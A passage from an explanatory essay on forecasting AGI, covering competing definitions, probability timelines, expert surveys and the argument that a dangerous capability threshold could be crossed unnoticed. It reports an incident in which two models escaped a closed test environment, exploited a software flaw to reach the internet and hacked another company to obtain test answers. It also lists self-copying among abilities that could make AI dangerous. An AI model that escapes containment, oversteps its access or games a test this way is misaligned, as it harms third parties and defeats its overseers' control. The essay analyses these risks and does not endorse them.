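# When artificial general intelligence might arrive, and whether anyone would know it had

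## What a forecast of AGI is a forecast of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, which does a single job such as playing backgammon. The leading AI companies aim to build AGI, and a small forecasting field tries to predict when they will succeed. Its members survey researchers, run prediction platforms, fit curves to past progress and publish personal estimates, which they have lately been revising within weeks of publishing them.

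Forecast dates for AGI vary widely. In November 2026 one well-known group of forecasters put a decisive step in 2027. A large survey of AI researchers in 2023 produced a middle estimate of 2047 for machines that can do every task, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, concludes that much of the apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different events under one name. That is the easier part to sort out, and the review adds that plenty of disagreement remains even among colleagues who share a definition and look at the same data.

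### Definitions

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg coined the term AGI in 2002, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on its history. Goertzel's definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control as well as the ability to solve new problems. Most later definitions cover only what a system can do. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its contract with Microsoft reportedly translated that into $100 billion in profits. The researcher François Chollet still emphasizes generality. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a machine could do many ordinary jobs from memory and still fall short of general intelligence.

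None of these is easy to put a date on. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* aims to define that phrase precisely enough to check the forecast against events. Forecasters who want others to be able to score their predictions have mostly moved to narrower terms, five of which matter here.

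The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a concept from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that a SAR "can fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a company with a SAR would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without AI. Formally, a SAR using 1% of a company's computing power must match the "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) of a staff on which everyone is as good as the top researcher. It must also be able to do all the company's coding with 5% of that computing power.

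The researcher Ryan Greenblatt introduced the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in 2024, according to Sarma and colleagues. The AI Futures Project adopted it for AI that is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually ...". To decide whether a system qualifies, the group imagines giving it the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and asks whether it could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It would not have to do them all at once; doing any tenth of them, on half the country's AI computing power, would be enough. A system that could plan and run the next round of AI experiments superbly, but saw too poorly to check a builder's photographs against an architect's drawings, would be a SAR and not a TED-AI.

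Survey researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they say arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Those tasks include physical work such as fitting a boiler, which software alone cannot do, and the machine must also do it for less than a plumber charges. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for machines that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is a much lower standard. Sarma and colleagues use both wordings, and at one point attach the older one to results from people who were asked the stricter question.

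Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when all human occupations become fully automatable. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that occupations are bundles of tasks, so FAOL should hardly differ from HLMI. Yet the researchers in the 2023 survey put FAOL 69 years later. 80,000 Hours suggests they may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep doing even if machines did every part of them better. Another possibility it raises is that respondents did not think very hard about the question.

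The definition used by Metaculus, a platform that pools the predictions of volunteer forecasters, does not fit anywhere on this scale. Its main AGI question sets four conditions, one of which requires general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours considers the definition both too strict and too lax. A system that could do every desk job in America but could not handle physical objects would count as TED-AI but fail the Metaculus conditions. Another system might meet all four conditions and still be unable to complete a months-long project, because the conditions do not test for long independent work or new scientific ideas.

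Comparing forecasters therefore requires fitting their forecasts to a common definition. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks how named researchers have changed their minds and applies one definition to all of them: "Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition is a loose fit for some of the researchers.

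Two forecasters who mean the same machine by "AGI" can also be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in ordinary products and from the moment when it visibly changes productivity or employment. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so electrification may be a poor guide. Still, a computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other events that people date under the name AGI, including the point at which humans drop out of AI research and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

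Some forecasts are also conditional. The dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that they had not made this clear before, and that some of them had been assuming it while their documentation implied the opposite. Someone who expects governments to slow development could accept every number in their model and still expect a later date.

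### How to read a timeline

A "timeline" in this field is a probability distribution over dates, usually drawn as a rising curve that shows, for each year, the chance that the event has happened by then. The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, so the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after it. The forecaster sees a 10% chance that the event comes before the curve's 10% point, and a 10% chance that it comes after the 90% point or never.

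Most published summaries give only the median, but two people with the same median can believe very different things. Suppose that at the end of 2026, Ana and Ben both give the end of 2035 as their median. Ana thinks a fairly well understood amount of work remains, and she bases her forecast on a bell curve centred on that date with a standard deviation of three years. The end of 2028 is seven years, or 2.33 standard deviations, before the centre, so she sees about a 1% chance that AGI will arrive by then.

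Ben thinks AGI will arrive once someone has the right idea, and that the idea has the same chance, *p*, of turning up each year until it does. A median of nine years requires (1 − *p*)⁹ to equal one half, so *p* is about 7.4%. The chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 is then 1 − 0.926², or about 14%.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by end of 2028 | 1% | 14% |
| 10% point | early 2032 | mid-2028 |
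| Median | end of 2035 | end of 2035 |
| 90% point | late 2039 | late 2056 |
| Chance of no arrival by end of 2045 | under 0.1% | 23% |

On Ana's view, an official deciding whether emergency plans must be ready by 2028 could nearly ignore the possibility of AGI by then, but Ben puts the chance at about one in six. Ben also has far more reason to start projects that take twenty years to produce benefits.

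Real forecasts look more like Ben's than Ana's, with an early peak and a long tail. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from the first half of 2026 by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses the forecast for TED-AI that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project held at the time. Its peak, the most likely year, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 10% and 90% points ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier, but the shape of the curve still illustrates Ord's point. If it were reported as "four years", almost everyone would hear "between three and five", when Kokotajlo meant that it could be next year or a quarter of a century away. Naming a year also creates a practical problem, because people tend to treat it as a deadline and write the forecaster off when it passes.

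A simple fix is to give two points instead of a median. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends this for the large surveys of AI researchers that the organisation runs. It pools the questions about tasks and occupations, and would report a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Two dates are less quotable, but much harder to mistake for a prediction of one particular year.

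### What AI can do in December 2026

Test results go out of date within months, and newer models have already replaced those tested in 2025, such as GPT-5, which scored 57% on one battery of human-style cognitive tests. Current models work as agents, writing and running code for long stretches without help. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported in spring 2026 that they often complete very large software jobs when the result is easy to check. Its measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the jobs a model can finish at a given success rate, counted in the hours a human expert would need. At a 50% success rate, the horizon on such jobs was around twenty times longer than on the standard tasks of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, it was a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks,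 so ability remains very uneven. AI also contributes heavily to making better AI. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited preliminary results that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research taste, at least on problems with checkable answers. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. A few writers argue that such systems already count as AGI, but the forecasters who track the SAR and TED-AI still place both in the future.

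### Current forecasts

The table below lists forecasts from the nearest date to the farthest. The survey rows come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which questioned 2,778 researchers. They predate everything discussed in the last few paragraphs. Where a forecaster has published a probability but no median, the table gives the probability.

| Who | Date made | Event | Median |
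|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR, if no one deliberately slows development much | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | somewhat under 50% for 2027; a surprise if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, according to 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | One system meeting four conditions, including robotics | 2033 |
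| Toby Ord, writing for Forethought | first half of 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| AI researchers, in the AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers, in the AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 |

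## The claim that no one knows how AGI will work

A common objection to every forecast in that table is that no one knows how AGI will work, so no one can say when it will arrive. People who raise it may mean any of these:

- There is no theory of intelligence that says what a machine needs in order to have it.
- Developers train today's systems instead of designing them, so they cannot read off how the results work.
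- No one knows whether today's methods, on a larger scale, are enough to produce AGI.

Hardly anyone disputes that there is no theory of how AGI will work, or that developers understand their own models poorly. The disagreement is mainly about whether current methods are enough to build AGI, and when it arrives depends most on the answer.

### No theory of intelligence

In *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares AI development with the Apollo programme. The engineers who built the Saturn rocket had theories of gravity and rocket engines, so they could calculate in advance how much fuel they needed to carry a given weight to the Moon. Evans thinks Isaac Newton could have done the calculation from their specifications. AI developers can see that larger models do better, but they can't calculate how large a model would have to be to run a hospital, or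 whether any size would be enough. Evans attributes this to the lack of a "coherent theoretical model" of general intelligence, one that would explain, for instance, why people seem to have more of it than dogs.

Evans also wrote that no one could plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and draw a line to where they meet. That is less true than it was in 2024, because METR's time horizon measures models in hours of human work. But there is no theory of how long a horizon AGI requires. A model that can finish month-long jobs might be able to run a laboratory, or it might fail at the first project that required building on what it learned in an earlier one.

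Researchers disagree even about what AGI would require. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened 24 experienced researchers to assess the field and published their report, with a survey, as AAAI (2025). Alan Mackworth, who led the chapter on robots and other "embodied" AI, presents the hypothesis that intelligence emerges as a physical body interacts with its surroundings. If so, an AI that only reads text or watches video would never learn how to act in the world. Three quarters of those who answered the survey's questions on this topic agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, over 60% of respondents also saw a role for symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic, the older alternative to neural networks) in any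 system that approaches human reasoning. A good theory would settle whether AGI needs a body or symbolic AI. Without one, Mackworth's chapter states only that researchers may have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks for a robot with human-level abilities.

Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science News that researchers do not know what they want, so they have neither a roadmap to AGI nor a reliable way to identify it (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*).

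None of this shows that AGI is far away, because engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first theory of heat engines in 1824. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the example of flight in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1903 the New York Times predicted that a working flying machine was one to ten million years away, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later.

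A good theory does not supply a date either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Leo Szilard was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly. Yet when Szilard warned the United States about atomic weapons in 1939, he could not have known that the first test was six years away.

These examples are all inventions that worked. People also tried to build perpetual-motion machines without a theory of heat, and the theory later showed that they could never have succeeded. AGI is in a better position because human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, though not that anyone is close to building it.

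### Why developers cannot explain their models

A programmer who writes tax software can point to the line that calculates a deduction, but the developers of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, cannot do the same for its abilities. They choose the model's overall structure, the text it will learn from and a measure of success. A training program then has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what comes next, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can write French or find a bug in a program, although nobody decided which numbers would produce those abilities. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems, again without specifying how.

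Evans says researchers understand these systems at a basic mechanical level and have theories about parts of them, but do not know why the whole works so well. The introduction to AAAI's report describes a growing focus on "emergent AI behaviors rather than on designed and validated properties", which it says makes sound testing more important than ever. Developers find out what a new model can do by trying it on tasks, so they may miss an ability that nobody thought to test.

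Not being able to explain how models work is a serious difficulty for anyone watching for a dangerous threshold. It has much less bearing on when AGI will arrive, since companies have kept producing better models without being able to explain the previous ones.

### Whether present methods are enough

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in early 2025 that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune (2025) reported. Scaling up means training larger models on more data with more computing power.

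Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, takes a similar view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He expected another age of research to begin in 2026. He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Sutskever thinks models have to learn more efficiently, as people do. He has ideas about how to achieve this but would not describe them, because AI researchers no longer discuss such things freely. Although he thinks something is missing, he expected AI that learns like a human, and goes on to become superhuman, within five to twenty years.

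One candidate for the missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep gaining skills from experience. A new employee who misreads the company's invoices in the first week has usually stopped by the second month. Developers stop adjusting a model's internal parameters before they release it, so a released model can work from notes about its mistakes, but its underlying skills do not change. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have debated an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes that no amount of further training will turn a system that learned by imitation into a continual learner. One reader replied that models have not learned by imitation alone for some time, and that the obstacle may be economic, because a company that trains a new model every couple of months gains little by letting the old one keep learning.

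Company leaders have been far more confident. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", according to Time (2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could come as early as 2026. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (2025), by the writer Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it in three to five years. Altman could be right without having a theory of intelligence, just as bakers knew how to make bread long before anyone knew what yeast was.

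There is a good case for this confidence. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent paragraph, and by 2025 LLMs were beating human experts on some graduate-level science questions. Over that period, models trained with more computing power were generally more capable. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that by 2030 developers will be able to train a model with 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about as large.

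Present methods may not have to reach AGI directly. If they can produce a SAR, an AI that does AI research better than the best humans, the SAR could look for whatever is still missing. If scaling stalled before then, the companies could assign their human researchers to the search. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought that the companies would all do this at about the same time, and that they had not done it yet only because scaling was still working.

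People on both sides have money at stake. Fortune notes that predictions like Altman's help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on hardware and energy. Sutskever, who says the field needs new ideas, has raised $3 billion for his own company.

In the AAAI survey, the most quoted evidence from outside the companies, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. They chose which topics to answer questions on; for example, only 31% chose embodied AI. The 76% may therefore be a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

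The press overstated this result. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it as a verdict on LLMs, although the question covered all current approaches. The question also gave no date, so someone who expects scaling to fail and a better method to appear by 2029 would have answered "unlikely", as would someone who expects AGI in 2100. It is also unclear what the respondents counted as scaling. When they answered, models that learn to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers had been on the market for only a few months, and respondents may have disagreed about whether these were a current approach or a new idea.

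The results of 2026 have made it harder for sceptics to argue that present methods can only rearrange what people have already written. In a 2025 panel that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Models also now often finish very large software jobs that are easy to check.

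They could still fall short of AGI. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, a model learns by trial and error much more easily when success is indisputable. The clearest cases are programming and mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not. A manager deciding whether to close a branch gets conflicting advice and may wait years to find out whether the decision was a mistake. AI research lies in between, because a developer can measure whether a change improved a model, but not whether a line of research is worth pursuing for the next two years. The 2026 results are therefore better evidence that present methods can produce a SAR than that they can produce a TED-AI, which has to match top experts at nearly everything.

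Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of the year's progress came from scale and how much from new ideas, because the companies keep their methods secret. The "present methods" of 2026 may already include something that a respondent to the AAAI survey would have called a breakthrough.

### What not knowing does to a date

Ignorance about how AGI will work is a reason to forecast a wider range of dates, though people often treat it as a reason to expect AGI later. For example, a forecaster who is unsure whether present methods are enough could assign a probability to each possibility and estimate the chance of AGI in each case. The numbers in this example are invented.

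| Possibility | Weight | AGI within 5 years | AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | 0.5 | 60% | 95% |
| AGI needs one new idea | 0.3 | 25% | 65% |
| AGI needs several new ideas | 0.2 | 5% | 25% |
| Overall | 1.0 | about 39% | 72% |

To get the overall chance, the forecaster multiplies each chance by its weight and adds the results. For AGI within five years, that is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.385, or 38.5%. Someone who had been certain that present methods were enough would have said 60%, so admitting doubt makes their forecast later. The same doubt also raises the estimate nearly eightfold, from 5%, for someone who had been certain that AGI needed several new ideas.

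Uncertainty about how many new ideas AGI needs can widen a forecast, making both early and late arrival more likely. For example, a forecaster who is sure that AGI needs exactly one new idea might see a 25% chance of AGI within five years and a 35% chance of no AGI within twenty. If the forecaster instead gives a 50% probability to one idea, 25% to fewer and 25% to more, the chance of AGI within five years rises to 29%, and the chance of no AGI within twenty rises to about 38%.

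The weights in a mixture like this also change as time passes. If five years go by without AGI, the forecaster should put less weight on present methods being enough, because AGI would probably have arrived by then if they were. With the weights in the table, that weight falls from 50% to about 33%. Hastings-Woodhouse says many people reason this way about 2030. They expect AGI either before then or much later, because computing power probably cannot keep growing at its present rate beyond 2030. By then, a single computing cluster could cost a trillion dollars.

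New evidence can also shift the weights in favour of an earlier date. A forecaster impressed by the 2026 results might change them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which would raise the overall chances to about 48% within five years and 82% within twenty.

### Multiplying a chain of steps

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders approached the same uncertainty very differently in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), their entry in an essay contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time. They set a high bar for transformative AGI, requiring it to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. They then listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

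| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
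| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Multiplying the probability of the technical and industrial steps, about 1.1%, by that of avoiding disasters, about 38%, gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that almost any framework that multiplies ten probabilities will give low odds. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of only 11%. They believed they had avoided the two obvious mistakes of overlooking alternative routes and treating linked steps as independent.

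Critics who replied to the essay thought Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had made both mistakes. One commenter questioned the 30% chance that war would derail progress, which rested largely on the danger of a conflict over Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production is concentrated. The commenter argued that the essay's chain of probabilities assumes chip production has already grown massively by that point, in which case Taiwan would probably matter much less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and said they might have anchored too much on where factories are today.

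Another commenter objected that strength at one step can make up for weakness at another. If researchers find algorithms much more efficient than the brain, AGI needs fewer chips and costs less to run, so several steps become easier at once. The commenter compared the method to a mistake about averages. If a student has an even chance of beating the average on each of five independent exams, the chance of beating it on all five is 1 in 32, but the chance of an above-average total is still about one half. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had not made this mistake, since their framework multiplies conditional probabilities. The commenter also withdrew part of the objection after noticing that the essay discusses algorithms more efficient than the brain and gives them a central role in the estimate.

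The complaint about missing routes weakened the essay's argument more. The essay includes events that could derail progress toward AGI, but none that could put it back on track. The commenter who had raised Taiwan suggested an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes the key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods the field with money. Giving each a 5% chance, and leaving every other number in the essay unchanged, raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they had not explicitly assigned these possibilities a probability, and that doing so would be very reasonable.

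The mixture and the chain both depend on guesses, but a bad guess distorts the chain's result more. In the mixture, moving a tenth of the weight from "present methods are enough" to "several new ideas" lowers the five-year chance from about 39% to 33%. In the chain, raising the estimated chance of low enough running costs from 16% to 48% triples the result, and lowering it to 2% cuts the result to an eighth.

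## The argument that a threshold could be crossed unknowingly

Doubt about how AGI will work widens a forecast, and it also supports a warning that developers might build a dangerous system before anyone realises what it can do. The argument runs as follows:

1. At some level of capability, the consequences of AI change in kind. An AI that could do AI research by itself, for example, might improve its successors faster than people could check them.
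2. No one can say where that level lies, whether in computing power, training data or test scores.
3. Each new system is a large step up from the one before it.
4. Systems just below the threshold give few warning signs, and people can explain those away.
5. So the first system past the threshold may already be running by the time anyone recognises it.

The threshold need not be AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) put it at the point where AI does AI research as well as human researchers do, which is close to a SAR. He expected a runaway in AI capability to follow, and said it had arguably already begun.

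### The fire-alarm essay

The claim about warning signs goes back to *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which opens with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

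According to Yudkowsky, each student glanced at the others to see whether this was an emergency, and saw people trying to look calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, and Yudkowsky could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. But an alarm solves the problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

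He argued that AI would only ever produce disputable signs that AGI was near. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned less about progress towards AGI than about chess, which needed less intelligence than they had supposed. He expected this to keep happening, because the first impressive feats AI achieved would be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thought DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, was a better sign of progress because its methods were more general, but he could not prove that to anyone who disagreed.

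He did not trust experts to warn of its arrival either, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and everyone else judges from their own knowledge. They also judge by how hard today's tools are to use, although a graduate student can do in a week roughly what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named scoring 80% or more on a test of ambiguous pronouns, at a time when the best systems scored 50 to 60%. Within months a system scored about 70%, which did not refute the prediction. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's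 confidence about the distant future was not based on any model of progress.

He imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI now does both and, as he predicted, informed people still disagree about how close AGI is. He also predicted that any general panic would be a coincidence, set off by something like a Hollywood film and focused on trivial dangers, but that prediction fits the events of 2026 badly.

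### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (reported in Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number of signatories later rose to 1,386, and they include Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing development.

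The AI workers are not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they want the option of a pause, not a pause itself (Beatrice Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). No company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had also been discussing the "need" to slow development.

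The statement followed an accident earlier that month, when two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to a test they were taking.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Yudkowsky said that a fire alarm provides common knowledge and that AI would never have it. The statement supplies some of it, since an employee who worries aloud about automated research can now point to the head of Anthropic. But the signatories are volunteers, so their number does not show what most of their colleagues think. The signatories also say it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress,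 and they cannot say where the threshold is.

### Whether anything changes at the threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the idea of a threshold with a comparison from nuclear physics in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*. In a lump of uranium, each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. The outcome depends on how many new neutrons each one leads to on average. If there are 1,000 neutrons at the start, an average of 0.99 leaves none after a thousand rounds, while an average of 1.01 leaves about 21 million. Adding a little uranium moves the average smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01 without changing the individual neutrons. The equivalent in AI would be each improvement leading to more than one further improvement of the same size. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made the same comparison with nuclear physics when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

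A system could also cross a threshold by combining abilities. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists four abilities an AI system might gain: copying itself out of its developer's computers, designing viruses, persuading people and doing AI research. A system with three of these might be manageable until a routine upgrade added the fourth.

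In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that nothing special happens when AI reaches AGI. They expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, because firms must reorganise around it and train people to use it. An announcement that a company had built AGI would therefore give businesses and governments no reason to act differently the next day. They also distinguish capability, which is a property of the AI system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. They argue that people can choose to keep AI under supervision however capable it becomes, and that companies have commercial reasons to do so.

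Narayanan and Kapoor even agree that "we won't know when AGI has been built". If AGI means outperforming people at most jobs, nobody can check until firms have tried the system in those jobs. If it means thinking as people do, nobody can see inside the system well enough to tell. If it means passing certain tests, a system may pass because its developers trained it for them. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this confusion harmless because they don't think AGI would have sudden consequences.

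Their case is strong against a threshold defined by jobs or economic growth, but weaker against one defined by AI research, because a company that builds a SAR can use it the same day, without waiting for the rest of the economy. They expect other bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing power and the need for real-world data, to limit the speed-up. But they concede they could be wrong about AI improving itself, and they want early warning systems for it. The Hugging Face break-in also counts against the idea that people decide how much power an AI has, since nobody had given those models access to the internet. However, OpenAI later deactivated the more capable of the two, so people could still take that power back.

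### Flight and the chain reaction

Yudkowsky's evidence that no one can see a threshold coming is mostly historical. He says Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. On the If Anyone Builds It website, he and Soares give the figure as a thousand years. Both versions come from later recollections, and the fifty-year one comes from a speech Wilbur gave in 1908. Yudkowsky also writes that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before Fermi oversaw the first one.

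These stories are about forecasts that failed, and people rarely retell the ones that came true. Yudkowsky grants this. People also said that flight was decades away when it really was, and he argues that the forecasters felt the same in both cases because they could not see how to do it. The stories still support the claim that even the leading builders can be badly wrong about a date two or three years ahead.

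Historical examples give much less support to the idea that a threshold could be crossed unknowingly. The Wright brothers could not have flown without knowing it. Fermi's team knew within minutes that their reactor worked, although people elsewhere learned of the project only when they read about Hiroshima. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly point out that the atomic bomb's builders could be in no doubt about whether they had succeeded.

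Fermi's team also had a defined threshold and a way to tell when they were nearing it, which AI developers lack. Szilard could not put a date on the bomb in 1939, but physicists already knew that *k*, the average number of new neutrons per neutron, had to exceed one. They could tell when *k* was getting close to one because the neutron count would rise steeply. Below the threshold, one neutron from outside leads to *k* more, those lead to *k*² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *k*) including the first. That total is 10 neutrons at *k* = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999.

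In late 1942 the team stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago and counted neutrons as the pile grew. As the pile neared the threshold, the count climbed towards infinity, so one divided by the count fell towards zero. The physicists plotted this falling value and extended the line to zero to predict roughly which layer would bring the pile to the threshold. They stopped adding layers after the 57th. On 2 December they pulled out the last control rod a little at a time, let *k* rise to about 1.0006, and shut the reactor down again.

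If they had kept stacking without the theory, they would still have seen the counts rise, but would not have known what the rise meant. AI developers are closer to that position, since they can see that larger models do better but not how large a SAR would have to be. The nearest thing to *k* is how much AI speeds up AI research, which Anthropic has begun to measure.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad and do not work out that mercury is the cause. This analogy fits the argument better than the one with flight, because the alchemists have plenty of evidence but no theory to explain it. But mercury poisoned people slowly and one at a time, so there was time to find the cause.

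### The size of the steps

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how warnings depend on the distance between one AI system and the next. It measures progress in powers of ten of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Each system is a distance *s* above the last, and warning signs appear only in systems within a distance *w* below the threshold.

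No one knows where the threshold is, so suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap *s* between one model and the next. The last model before the crossing gives a warning only if it is less than *w* below the threshold. The chance of a warning is therefore *w*/*s*, or 100% if *w* is at least as large as *s*.

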